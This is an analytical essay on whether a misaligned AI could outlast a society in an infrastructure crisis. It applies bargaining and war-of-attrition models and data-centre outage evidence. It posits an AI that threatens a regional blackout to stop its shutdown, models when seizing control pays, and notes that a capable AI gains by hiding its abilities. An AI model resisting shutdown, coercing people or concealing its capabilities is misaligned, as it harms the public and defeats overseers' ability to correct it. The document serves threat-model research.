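# Cost tolerance of a misaligned AI and of human societies in infrastructure crises

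## The claimed advantage of an attacker that feels no pain

Coercion is the use of threatened or inflicted harm to make someone change what they do. States coerce one another with bombing and blockades, and kidnappers coerce families. People who study the risks of advanced AI ask whether a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject, could coerce a whole society. Such a system might cause or threaten an infrastructure crisis, which is a deliberate and lasting loss of electricity, water, communications or similar services. People would start to die within days. People often argue that the humans would give way first because the AI would lose almost nothing.

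No such crisis has taken place. All the evidence comes from human conflicts, machines built for other purposes, and simulations, none of which closely matches the imagined contest.

### An AI in control of part of a grid

Suppose it is January, and an AI has gained control of part of a regional grid that supplies four million people. Its developer has noticed that it is working against its instructions and has started to shut it down, copy by copy. The AI tells the government that it will black out the region indefinitely unless the shutdown stops. To prove it can, it cuts power to one city for an hour. The AI runs in three data centres, two of which draw their power from the same grid.

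Parts of this scenario already appear in the literature on AI risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes power grids and water systems as more fragile than they may appear, with some components that take years to replace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists intrusion into critical systems among the ways a misaligned AI could gain bargaining leverage, and treats it as a misconception that an AI must be conscious to be a threat. An AI that could stop anyone from switching it off would have no need to bargain, so the scenario assumes a moderately powerful system that still needs people to do something or refrain from something. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a rogue AI attacks infrastructure to increase its power while still depending on human labour because robotics has not caught up.

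The economist Thomas Schelling drew the line between these two situations in the 1960s. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separated brute force, which takes what it wants, from coercion, which makes the other side hand it over. Brute force works against weeds and floods. Coercion needs a victim who can choose, who understands the demand, and who believes that the harm will stop if he complies. (That last belief goes by the name of assurance.)

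Carrying out the threat would hurt both sides. In the region, pumps, heating and hospitals would fail. The AI would lose two of its three data centres once their backup fuel ran out, and investigators would have good reason to look for the third. Schelling pointed out that opposing pains, unlike opposing armies, cannot cancel each other out, so the AI's losses would not restore heating to anyone's home. If neither side can overpower the other, the outcome depends on which can bear its losses longer.

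Cost tolerance is how much loss a side will accept before it concedes. A side's stake is the difference to it between prevailing and conceding. Resolve is determination to hold out, and it depends on the value of the stake as well as on the costs. In a talk summarised in *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), from the US defence research programme SMA, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer emphasised that observers cannot see resolve directly. They have to infer it from the situation, including the costs of backing down, and from traits such as patience and appetite for risk. If an AI planned to outlast a country, each would have to guess the other's breaking point.

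### Two arguments about who gives way

The argument for the AI's advantage runs as follows.

1. The AI does not suffer. Cold, thirst and grief play no part in its decisions.
2. It can suspend itself. In self-suspension an AI stops its own operation, keeps its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and its current state in storage, and resumes later. A month without power need be no worse for it than an hour.
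3. People cannot pause their need for water, heat and medical care, so every further day of outage brings further deaths.
4. When both sides are losing, the side that loses less per day outlasts the other.

These premises imply that the humans concede first. If both sides can foresee this, the humans may as well concede before the power goes out, in which case the AI gets its way just by sending a message.

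The opposing argument grants that people would lose more per day, and denies that this decides the matter.

1. How long a side holds out depends on its stake as well as its daily cost. A society that drops the shutdown leaves a hostile system running with its hand on the grid, and it may value avoiding that enough to accept terrible losses.
2. Suspension exposes the AI. While it is stopped it cannot watch its pursuers, move its copies or answer an attack, and the humans go on searching. The chance per day that they find, isolate or delete it is the removal risk.
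3. Threatened people often harden. Harm meant to weaken a target can increase its resolve instead, an effect known as provocation.

So the side that suffers more may still be the side that stays in longer.

The side that loses more each day can still hold out longer if it has more at stake. Suppose one side loses 2 units a day over a stake worth 10, and the other loses 10 a day over a stake worth 200. If each will accept losses up to the value of its stake, the first stops after five days and the second after twenty. Comparing only their daily losses would give the wrong winner. This arithmetic is crude, because real contestants would reason about future losses and about each other, as in the war of attrition, a game in which both sides lose something every day until one concedes. But it shows that the claim about daily losses needs the extra assumption that the two stakes are about equal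 when each is measured in its owner's terms, and it is hard to see why they should be.

Coercion also depends on the size of the demand, since Schelling's condition is that compliance must be less bad for the victim than the threatened harm. An AI that asked for something small, such as a week's delay, would easily meet that condition. The demand in the scenario is large, and doubts about whether the AI would keep a deal make it effectively larger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that an AI bent on preserving itself would probably keep a deal only until it had the means to take over. A government that believes this would expect a concession to pause the harm but leave it facing a stronger opponent later.

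Feeling no pain still has some value in bargaining. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies a standard model of war to conflict between AI and humanity. In this model, fighting gives each side a chance of winning the whole prize, minus the cost of the fight, while a bargain gives each side a guaranteed share. If the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning, and fighting would cost the AI 10 and the humans 30, then the AI expects 40 from fighting and will refuse any smaller share. The humans expect 20, so they would let the AI have as much as 80. If the AI's cost falls to zero, its minimum rises to 50, while the most the humans would give stays at 80. Feeling no pain therefore lets the AI hold out for somewhat more, but the humans' limit still depends on their own costs and prospects. This calculation treats the chance of winning as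 fixed, however, and the two arguments differ over that chance in a contest of endurance.

### Three kinds of cost for an AI

The claim that an AI has the advantage owes much of its appeal to the word "cost", which can mean suffering, setbacks or danger. A person in an unheated flat experiences all three together, but an AI can face setbacks and danger without suffering.

The claim that the attacker feels no pain concerns one kind of cost, felt suffering. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports the claim. It argues that AI systems prefer some responses to others, but that nothing feels good or bad to them because they have no drive of their own and no precarious supply of resources to protect. This reasoning fits a chatbot better than the system in the scenario, which is fighting to keep a precarious supply of electricity. Experiments have not yet shown whether such a system would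 feel anything. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) reviewed three studies that reported something like pleasure, pain or emotion in language models. He set consciousness aside and asked only whether the internal states they found play the same role as pleasant and unpleasant states in people. He concluded that researchers have yet to test key aspects of that role, and that their methods do not cleanly separate it from mere preferences or role-play.

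Even if an AI did have something like pain, it might not concede sooner. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found an internal pattern linked to pain in all 25 open-weight models they examined. The pattern responded to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering in the user. They then artificially strengthened the pattern in several models and offered those models buttons with described consequences. Steered and fine-tuned models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, against 0 to 5 per cent without the intervention. They did so even when the button offered them nothing in return. *The Pain Axis* interprets this more as a breakdown in harm avoidance than as an attempt to escape the state. The models were modest, the intervention was artificial, and pressing a button is very different from holding a power grid hostage, but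 the result doesn't support the hope that a suffering AI would be an easier opponent.

An AI that feels no pain can still lose progress towards its goal. It falls behind whenever it stops working towards that goal, as it does when suspended. Harming people can also set it back. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. In the model, unrestrained theft drives people to flee or to produce only enough to live on, which reduces the AI's future income. This assumes that the AI wants what humans produce; an AI that needed nothing from them would avoid this loss. A month's delay may also matter little to an AI that cares as much about results in a century as about results next week.

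The AI also risks humans deleting every copy of it, which would leave none to pursue its goal, and patience does not protect against that. At an illustrative removal risk of 2 per cent a day, the AI has a 55 per cent chance of lasting a month and a 16 per cent chance of lasting ninety days. It may feel nothing and still face a very large expected loss by its own reckoning. Only an AI indifferent to its own survival would disregard this risk, and such an AI would not have demanded an end to the shutdown.

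Schelling wrote that suffering requires a victim that "can feel pain or has something to lose". By this wording, an attacker that feels no pain could still suffer if it has something to lose. A few pages later he remarked that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle, but the vehicle he had in mind has no aims. The AI in the scenario has announced an aim by making its demand, and its opponents can threaten whatever it is trying to protect.

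### Where balance-of-resolve reasoning comes from

The balance of resolve is the practice of predicting a conflict's outcome by comparing the two sides' resolve. It developed during the Cold War in work on nuclear deterrence and on how states bargain in a crisis, and scholars later applied similar reasoning to wars between states and insurgents. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of coercion to Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling described the war in Algeria as less a test of military strength than of which side would first find the pain unbearable.

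Nine years later the political scientist Andrew Mack asked why strong states lose such wars. France had held Indochina for over sixty years with a local army of about 15,000 men, then lost it in 1954 with nearly 200,000 in the field. The United States sent half a million troops to Vietnam and also withdrew. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, attributed these defeats to what each side had at stake. The insurgents could not invade France or the United States, so for the larger power the war was one concern among many, and its casualties and taxes caused political disputes at home. The insurgents were fighting for survival and could win by avoiding defeat. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, summarizes this as the claim that the more resolved side wins regardless of material resources. One of his objections is that strong states often treat distant wars as if their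 own survival depended on them.

Each side in the grid scenario has some advantage under Mack's reasoning. The AI resembles the insurgents in that its existence is at stake, it is hard to find, and it needs only to avoid defeat while political pressure builds on its opponent. The people deciding how to answer the AI's message would feel the harm indirectly, through that pressure, since most of them would not be the ones freezing in their homes. But the humans also resemble the insurgents, because they are being harmed at home, whereas Mack's big nations fought abroad while their own cities were safe. Mack contrasted American divisions over Vietnam with Britain under Nazi attack, where the outside threat united society.

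He also argued that this kind of unity arises only if people see the threat as aimed at all of them and regard resistance as a workable alternative to surrender. By his account, most people in occupied Europe did not see resistance as workable until the war seemed to be turning against Germany. People in their second week without power would need some reason to believe that their engineers could find the AI or restore the grid without its consent.

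## Theory: who gives way first when both sides are losing

The war of attrition is the simplest model of a contest of endurance. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1974 to study animal conflicts, and economists have since applied it to strikes, price wars and political lobbying. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) analyses a general form in which each of two players chooses a time to concede if the other has not already done so. Conceding later leaves a player worse off than conceding earlier, and at any moment a player does better if the other concedes first. An infrastructure crisis would fit this model if neither side could end it by force. On any day, the government could call off the shutdown or the AI could hand back the grid, but each would prefer the other to concede first.

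### How long each side can hold out

Suppose a side loses a fixed amount c every day and gains a stake worth V if the other side concedes. If it wins after t days, its net gain is V − ct, so holding out for longer than V/c days produces a net loss even if it wins. If the humans have a stake of 100 and lose 10 a day, their limit is 10 days, while an AI with a stake of only 50 that loses 1 a day has a limit of 50 days.

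Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, points out that only the ratio of stake to cost matters to a player. The two sides can therefore measure their stakes and costs in different units, and nobody has to work out how many lost hours of computing equal a death.

With these numbers the humans run out first, as the argument from painlessness predicts. But the numbers are invented, and plausible changes to them reverse the order. If conceding would mean a lasting loss of control, the humans' stake might be 1,000, and their limit would rise to 100 days. The AI's costs may also be higher than they look. Suppose it runs a removal risk of 2 per cent a day, and its future is worth 500 to it. The risk then costs it 10 a day on top of the original 1, and a stake of 50 divided by 11 gives less than five days. (How large the risk would really be is a question for engineers.)

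| Assumptions | Humans' limit | AI's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human stake 100, cost 10 a day; AI stake 50, cost 1 a day | 10 days | 50 days |
| Human stake rises to 1,000 | 100 days | 50 days |
| AI also runs a 2% daily removal risk to a future worth 500, of which it could keep 450 by conceding | 100 days | under 5 days |
| Same removal risk, but conceding means deletion | 100 days | about 119 days |

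The last two rows differ so much because removal risk pushes the AI to concede only if conceding would make it safer. An AI that has 500 if it prevails and 450 if it concedes can protect a great deal by conceding early. In the January scenario, however, an AI that concedes goes back to being shut down copy by copy. If that leaves it with nothing, its stake is the whole 500, and being caught is no worse for it than conceding. It should then hold out until its chance of surviving no longer justifies its running costs. With these numbers that takes about 119 days, by which time its chance of having survived is 9 per cent. So a search that would make one AI concede within a week could leave another, with nothing to gain by conceding, holding out for four months, though the search might still find it. For the search to work as pressure, a government would have to offer something in return for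 surrender, such as storing the weights instead of deleting them, and the AI would have to believe the offer.

The humans' limit of 100 days also depends heavily on the assumption that the tenth week of a blackout is no worse than the first. If the daily cost starts at 10 and grows by 10 per cent a day, the limit falls to 25 days.

V/c is also only a limit on how long a side can sensibly plan to hold out at the start, and we can't use it to predict when that side will quit. After ten days the humans in the first row have lost 100, and conceding won't recover it. If they expect the AI to give in tomorrow, it is well worth losing another 10 to win 100. Whether to go on always depends on what the other side seems likely to do next, which makes the theory awkward to apply.

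### Why the side with lower costs need not win

Suppose both sides know all the numbers in the first row. The contest then has several equilibria, which are pairs of plans where neither side could do better by changing only its own plan.

In one equilibrium, the humans concede at once because they expect the AI to hold out indefinitely, and in another, the AI concedes at once because it expects the same of the humans. The second is possible even though the humans would lose more by holding out indefinitely than they could ever win, because the AI's immediate concession means they never have to do it. Hendricks and colleagues showed that such lopsided equilibria always exist.

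The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side concedes at random at a steady daily rate just high enough to keep the other willing to continue. The humans lose 10 a day and gain 100 if the AI concedes, so they will continue only if the AI has at least a 10 per cent chance of conceding each day. The AI loses 1 a day and gains 50 if the humans concede, so it needs only a 2 per cent chance. The AI therefore concedes at 10 per cent a day and the humans at 2 per cent, and the humans win about five times in six.

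In this equilibrium, the side with the lower cost gives in faster. The algebra is right, but the prediction is hard to believe. The AI's low cost gives it no reason to give up. Its rate of concession is high only because the humans, who are suffering, would stay in only if the AI were likely to concede soon. Myatt calls this equilibrium quirky, and other theorists have looked for a reason to rule it out.

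### What a small chance of stubbornness changes

Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, found such a reason by adding a small chance that each player was following a specified "irrational" strategy. For some choices of these strategies, only one equilibrium remained, and in it the weaker player conceded immediately. Being more impatient makes a player weaker.

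*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two players who make incompatible demands on a prize. Each has some chance of being an obstinate type that will never accept less than it has demanded. A rational player can pass for an obstinate one by waiting. The longer a player waits, the surer its opponent becomes that the player is obstinate, because a rational one would have had more chances to give in. Eventually, only an obstinate player can still be holding out.

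Both sides must reach that point on the same day. If the AI reached it first, rational humans would be certain that it would never concede, and would surrender that day. But then a rational AI would not concede just beforehand, since it could wait a little longer and collect the prize, and that contradicts the steady rate of concession. The side that would take longer to establish its reputation can therefore reach that point on the same day as the other only by conceding at the very start with some probability. If it does not concede then, its opponent has good reason to believe that it may never do so.

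A side needs −ln(z)/λ days to establish that it is obstinate, where z is the initial chance that it is and λ is its daily rate of concession. Abreu and Gul's players lose from delay because they are impatient, but the same steps work with fixed daily costs. With the rates from the mixed equilibrium and a 1 per cent chance of obstinacy on each side, the AI needs 46 days and the humans need 230. To catch up, the humans must concede at the start with a probability of about 97 per cent, so the AI's low cost now wins it the contest almost every time.

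The same calculation can also favour the humans. If their stake is 1,000 and the AI's daily cost is 11, the humans need 21 days and the AI needs 460, so the AI gives in at the start about 99 times in 100. Whenever the two sides are equally likely to be obstinate, the side with the smaller V/c must catch up. In that case the rule of thumb is right about which side loses, but the loser usually quits at once instead of holding out to its limit.

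Obstinacy can outweigh cost, however. In the first case, where the AI has every advantage, the humans would need a 40 per cent chance of being obstinate to match an AI with a 1 per cent chance. That would be high for a person haggling over a car, but it seems more plausible for a government that is forbidden by law to concede, or whose voters would remove any minister who proposed conceding. The theory takes these chances as given and offers no way to estimate them.

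An AI might be able to make itself obstinate. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans cannot, perhaps by fine-tuning themselves or by opening their workings to inspection. If an AI could prove that it would never give in, rational humans would have nothing to gain by waiting. However, DiGiovanni's model concerns AIs bargaining with each other, and a cabinet may not be able to check such a proof during a blackout. The model also allows a player to block itself from learning of the other's commitment, to show that the commitment cannot influence it. This is risky because the other player may do the same, and if their locked-in demands are incompatible, the result is conflict.

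In Abreu and Gul's model, a bigger demand weakens a player's position. If two players are equally patient and equally likely to be obstinate, and one demands 80 per cent of the prize while the other demands 60, the player demanding 80 needs twice as long to establish its reputation and has to make the opening concession. Bigger demands also waste more of the prize. When two evenly matched players both demand 80 per cent, each can expect only about 20 per cent, and delay destroys the other 60.

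Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer had people play this game with obstinate types built in, and the subjects imitated those types, broadly as the theory predicts. The study also found signs that some subjects made concessions in their opening demands, which the basic model leaves out. But the subjects did not risk losing essential services such as heating.

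Ramos-Mercado, in *Reasons for Peace*, applies the model to wars in which one side can inflict much higher costs. The weaker side sometimes concedes at the outset. If it doesn't, the stronger side makes concessions faster from then on, so in the contests that actually take place, the side with higher costs is again more likely to win, as in the mixed equilibrium. In the first case above, the humans concede at once about 97 times in 100, but if they get past the first day, they win about five times in six. Anyone who counted only the blackouts that lasted would conclude that the side suffering more usually wins.

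This offers another explanation for Mack's puzzle about big nations losing small wars. Ramos-Mercado tested the model on two centuries of conflicts and found that in about a quarter of the wars, one side faced an enemy with ten times its military capacity. States that started disputes tended to have the military advantage, but that advantage was smaller in the disputes that became wars. This pattern fits a model in which the most unequal disputes end before any fighting, though it also fits other explanations.

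### When neither side knows the other's resolve

So far each side has known the other's stake and costs, and has been unsure only whether the other side was obstinate. In a real crisis the stakes would be uncertain as well. The government might not know what the AI wanted, and the AI might not know how much voters would put up with.

Myatt studies games where each player knows its own stake but has only a general idea of the other's. If the two players look alike from outside, there is an equilibrium in which the one with the higher stake plans to wait longer and wins. Each day that a player stays in then rules out some of the lower stakes it might have had. This gives both sides a reason to continue even if both suspect they will lose.

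The outcome changes when one player merely looks stronger. A player looks stronger if the ratio of its chance of having a stake above a given level to its opponent's chance grows without limit as that level rises. Myatt adds a small disturbance to the game, such as a slight chance that a player is unable to quit, and shrinks it towards zero. In the limit, the weaker-looking player almost always quits at the very beginning, even if its actual stake is higher than its opponent's. This result requires an extremely small disturbance. With a larger one, the weaker-looking player quits quickly but not immediately, and players who look nearly alike still fight.

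If this carries over to a crisis between humans and an AI, the belief that the AI would outlast people could by itself largely decide the outcome. A government that valued its independence enormously might still give in immediately, because everyone, including the government, expected humans to give in first. Both sides would also have good reason to advertise their endurance before a crisis began. But Myatt assumes that the two players share the same general idea of how strong each of them looks. States get such ideas from past wars, and humans and AIs have no past wars to learn from.

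Misjudging the other side's stake can also make a threat fail. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that powerful states can fail to coerce weaker ones when they underestimate how much the issue matters to the weaker state and so commit too little force. Overestimating the stake can also be dangerous, because a state that thinks coercion would take too much effort may decide to fight instead. An AI that assumed people seek only their own comfort might underestimate their stake. Overestimating it is more worrying, since an AI that thought people would never yield might stop bargaining and try to disable them. Slantchev's theory treats each side as a single rational actor, which fits the AI in the scenario better than it fits a country whose ministries disagree.

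### Patience and the division of a prize

A war of attrition ends with one side getting everything it asked for. Many disputes end in a compromise, and here too the more patient side has an advantage. The standard result comes from a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to split a prize. If a player rejects an offer, both wait a round, and then that player makes the next offer. Each player has a discount factor δ, which is the value today of getting one unit a round from now. A patient player has a δ close to 1.

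Whoever is proposing needs to offer only enough to stop the other from waiting, and that is δ times what the other would get as the proposer in the next round. Roldán (2017), in slides titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, writes this as a pair of equations, one for each player, whose solution gives the first proposer a share of

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ belongs to the first proposer and δ₂ to the other player. If both have a δ of 0.9, the first proposer gets 53 per cent. If an AI with a δ of 0.99 makes the first offer to humans with a δ of 0.9, it gets 0.1/0.109, or 92 per cent. They agree in the first round, so the humans give up almost everything without any delay taking place.

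A side is patient in this sense if a settlement loses little value to it by coming later. An AI that feels no pain can still be impatient, because a deal in March could be worth much less to it than one in January if engineers deleted half its copies in between.

Removal risk works the same way. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that faces a fixed chance p of permanent shutdown at each step. This risk reduces the AI's discount factor from δ to δ(1 − p). In the example, if each round lasts a day, a 2 per cent daily removal risk lowers the AI's δ from 0.99 to 0.97 and its share from 92 to 79 per cent. A 10 per cent daily risk lowers its share to about half.

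An AI in a hurry may have better options than conceding. In Saklakov's model, it can also try to seize control. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, its future under human control is worth about 50 times what it earns in a step. Seizing control is worth 99 times that amount, minus a one-off loss, because the shutdown risk disappears. The AI therefore gains by attacking unless the loss exceeds about 49 steps of earnings. This assumes that the attack always succeeds. If it worked half the time and failure meant deletion, attacking would be worth 49.5 steps of earnings before subtracting the loss, and the AI would do slightly better not to attack. So the same pressure that weakens the AI's bargaining position can push it towards violence if it thinks violence would work.

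It is also doubtful that Rubinstein's formula describes the humans. In a blackout, people are dying, which is a daily loss rather than a preference for early settlement. One could represent that loss with a low discount factor, but the factor would then not be measuring impatience.

Abreu and Gul note that when players can make offers very often, shares in Rubinstein's model depend heavily on who can make a new offer sooner after a rejection. An AI that answers in a second would get nearly the whole prize from a cabinet that takes a day, even if the two were equally patient. Abreu and Gul regard this dependence on procedure as a weakness. In their own model, the speed of offers stops mattering once both sides can make them often. As the chance of obstinacy shrinks, shares come to depend only on the rates at which the players discount the future, provided that each side has a wide range of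 possible demands. If the humans discount at 10 per cent a day and the AI at 1 per cent, the AI gets ten elevenths. A 2 per cent daily risk of removal raises the AI's rate to 3 per cent and lowers its share to ten thirteenths.

The humans would not know the AI's discount factor, and this could leave them with less. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* considers a player who is unsure which of two levels of patience her opponent has. It shows that, when obstinate types never change their demands, she gets almost exactly what she would have got if her opponent were known to be the more patient type. In the example above, an AI that was secretly as impatient as the humans could still take about nine tenths of the prize, as long as they thought it might be the patient type. Evidence that the AI was running out of time would therefore help them a great deal.

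### Models of conflict between humans and AI

Of these theorists, only DiGiovanni and Saklakov had AI in mind. Researchers who model conflict between humans and AI mostly treat it as a war or a lasting division of resources. Goldstein uses political scientist James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war to argue that humans and AI would find agreement unusually hard.

One reason is that the two sides may misjudge their strength. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 100. At even odds, each side expects 40 from fighting, which leaves room for a deal. If each side instead thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. Benchmark scores do not translate into chances of victory, there are no earlier wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and the two sides may interpret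 the same evidence differently. Some people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent, and so take their own victory for granted.

A blackout might correct some of the two sides' misjudgments about each other's endurance, because each day would show both sides how well the other was coping. However, both would suffer losses while they learned.

The other main reason is shifting power. Suppose the two sides will have to divide a prize of 100 once a year for four years, and that a war now would settle all four divisions but destroy a fifth of each year's prize. At even odds, each side expects 160 from fighting now. If the humans wait a year and the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, it can limit them to 8 in each of the remaining three years, or 24 in all. To make waiting worthwhile, the AI would have to give them 136 in the first year, but only 100 is available.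 It might promise them more later, but once it was stronger nothing would force it to keep the promise. The humans therefore do better by fighting at once, although both sides would prefer a deal that could be enforced.

Goldstein observes that a bargain over an AI's off-switch is also a bargain over power, since whoever wins it is stronger in the next dispute. The AI in the January scenario is making this kind of demand, and a ransom in money would be easier to agree on.

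Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could agree on limits once a conflict had begun. Warring states often spare each other's civilians because each has civilians of its own to protect. An AI might offer to leave the hospitals connected, but it has no hospitals that the humans could spare in return. Goldstein borrows a remedy from the physicist Leo Szilard, which is to publish a list matching each human city to a particular computing cluster, so that the humans at least have something to hold hostage. The argument assumes rational players with roughly equal power. Goldstein concludes that conflict is more likely than in an ordinary human dispute, but does not give a probability. Because the argument treats war as a lottery with fixed odds, it does not cover which side would tire first.

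The humans' threats have to be credible too. In the benchmark version of Thompson's model of trade and theft, humans can punish an AI that steals, for instance by capping its electricity or computing power. The threat deters theft only if punishing the AI would harm the humans less than tolerating the theft, because otherwise they would have no reason to carry it out. An AI that controls part of a grid could make punishing it more harmful to humans. If cutting off its data centre also cut off the surrounding city, the humans might never impose a sanction that had seemed to do them little harm.

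Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, compares what people would have under a peaceful agreement with what they had before AI. In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the humans' share and s is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, humans held the whole stock (x = 1) and s was 1, so welfare was 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive for people, they need at least one fifth of the stock to be no worse off than before.

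Now suppose that the AI does not care about people and no longer needs anything from them. Every unit it leaves to them is a loss, which it will accept only to avoid a larger one. Mohseni writes γ for what the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources. The AI will never leave people a share larger than γ, so they can keep more than their earlier welfare only if γ is greater than one fifth. If people could reduce the AI's output by 30 per cent, both sides would prefer a share between 20 and 30 per cent to conflict. But if they could reduce it by only 10 per cent, no share that the AI would accept would restore their earlier welfare.

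An AI that still depends on people has more to lose. If it would lose 15 per cent of its output without human labour and institutions, the humans need to threaten only a further 5 per cent. The AI in the January scenario would depend on people far more than that, because they run its power stations and make its chips. But γ is a fraction, so the same damage gives the humans less leverage as the AI grows. Damage worth 30 units is 30 per cent of output for an AI that produces 100 units, but only 3 per cent for one that produces 1,000.

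The model treats patience as part of the AI's bargaining power, a separate parameter that also covers its speed and its ability to commit itself. Bargaining power determines which split the two sides settle on when the condition on γ shows that an acceptable one exists. Mohseni tried about 16,000 combinations of parameters, with γ set to zero and an AI that did not care about people. A split that benefited both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but humans came out ahead in only 37 per cent because of the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much an AI could gain from patience even when it needed people.

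The model also gives a reason for the misjudgements that worry Goldstein. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then a highly capable AI benefits from hiding its abilities, whether it is well-behaved or misaligned. A government that relied on tests of those abilities could enter a crisis underestimating its opponent.

Mohseni assumes without showing that as AI becomes more capable it will need people less, suffer less from conflict and bargain harder. The model also leaves out the passage of time. If bargaining fails, each side receives a fixed payoff, whereas in a blackout the humans' losses would mount daily and the AI might be caught at any time. To apply the condition to the January scenario, one would need to know how much of the AI's output its pursuers could destroy, and how much the AI would destroy by cutting the power to its own data centres.

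## Engineering evidence: what a power outage costs an AI

How much an AI would harm itself by cutting the power depends on how well it can do without electricity. The argument that it has an advantage over human societies assumes that a long outage would harm it no more than a short one. Engineers have not observed an AI during a blackout that it caused, but they routinely stop and restart large computer systems, and several incidents in 2025 and 2026 show what happens when a data centre loses power, cooling or part of its building.

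### Stopping and starting again

An AI that suspends itself has to save its weights and its working state, both of which disks can hold without power. The weights are fixed once training ends and are stored in ordinary files. The working state is whatever the AI has built up since it started the job, such as its plan, its notes and any passwords it has collected.

Training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which fail along the way, so operators save the run at intervals and go back to the last saved copy when something breaks. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a report from the data-centre advisory firm Uptime Institute, notes that AI training sites repeatedly stop and restart their runs for this reason. A sudden power failure erases the work done since the last save, but an AI that had planned the blackout could avoid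 that loss by saving first.

Physical damage to a data centre can still destroy stored data. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. About six months later Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of the damaged zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had recovered by then, because they had backups elsewhere or could still copy their data out. An AI with copies in several places would have the same protection.

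Resuming is harder than stopping because it takes power, chips that can run the model, and something to start the program. A timer could start it, but only on a machine that is already on. After a total loss of power, staff have to restart the data centre. Donnellan and colleagues point out that even a brief interruption can mean a long recovery while systems restart and staff repair or replace damaged equipment. The staff also choose which programs to load. If an AI goes down with a site its opponents run, it depends on them to restart it, and they would have no reason to load a program that had just blacked out the region.

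An AI's weights don't change while it is offline, but its access to outside systems goes out of date. Administrators change passwords and close accounts, and engineers fix the software flaws that let it in. The AI in the January scenario could restart after a month with no data lost but no way to access the grid.

### A data centre in a blackout

Two of that AI's three data centres draw power from the grid it threatens to cut. When the grid fails, batteries immediately take the load until diesel generators start. This changeover is a weak point. Donnellan and colleagues asked 129 operators for the most common causes of their power-related outages, allowing up to three answers each. Failures of the battery-backed supply came up in 39 per cent of replies, failures of the switch from grid to generator in 34 per cent, and generator failures in 28 per cent.

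Still, the switch to backup power can work across a whole region. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost power for about 23 hours. emergenCITY's *What happens to the Internet when the power goes out* says core internet services stayed up because data centres switched to emergency power. The cloud company UpCloud ran its Madrid site on generators that day and reported no visible interruption for customers.

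After the first day or two of an outage, a data centre's operation depends on its fuel supply. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) gives a limit of 48 hours of stored diesel, while Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* gives up to 96 hours for data centres generally. Large AI sites need a lot of fuel. Plans for one data centre in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 diesel generators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Dilemma Series* describes a 500-megawatt site that might need more than 200 lorry deliveries in a short resupply window. The company sells backup power and argues against diesel, but its number is plausible, since at roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour such a site would burn about 3 million litres a day, or around a hundred tanker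 loads.

Those lorries may not come, because a grid failure can disrupt diesel supplies, as Donnellan and colleagues warn, and the region's hospitals and waterworks would need the same fuel. Pollution permits would also restrict the generators, since Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generation could reach an important American emissions threshold within hours. A government could waive such rules in an emergency, but it would be unlikely to do so for an AI that was attacking it. The AI's two sites on the failed grid would therefore have roughly two to four days of power, and less if the staff turned the generators off.

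A site that generates its own power could last longer, but few sites do this. Cleanview (2026) found roughly 90 gigawatts of on-site generation in companies' plans, of which about 2 gigawatts were running in mid-2026. Three quarters of that running capacity was at the two Colossus sites near Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. On-site gas turbines still need a pipeline, and they break down. In July 2026 the turbines at a small off-grid data centre in Virginia stopped for 24 hours and the site switched to diesel, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026).

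AI data centres need cooling as well as power. A modern rack of AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack, and needs liquid to carry the heat away. In late 2025 a maintenance mistake stopped the chillers at a data centre that served the exchange company CME, and trading systems around the world were down for 11 hours. Cold weather can also disrupt cooling, so an AI that blacked out a region in winter would put its own cooling at risk. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reports that the large site at Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, had an outage of several days when extreme winter weather affected its liquid cooling.

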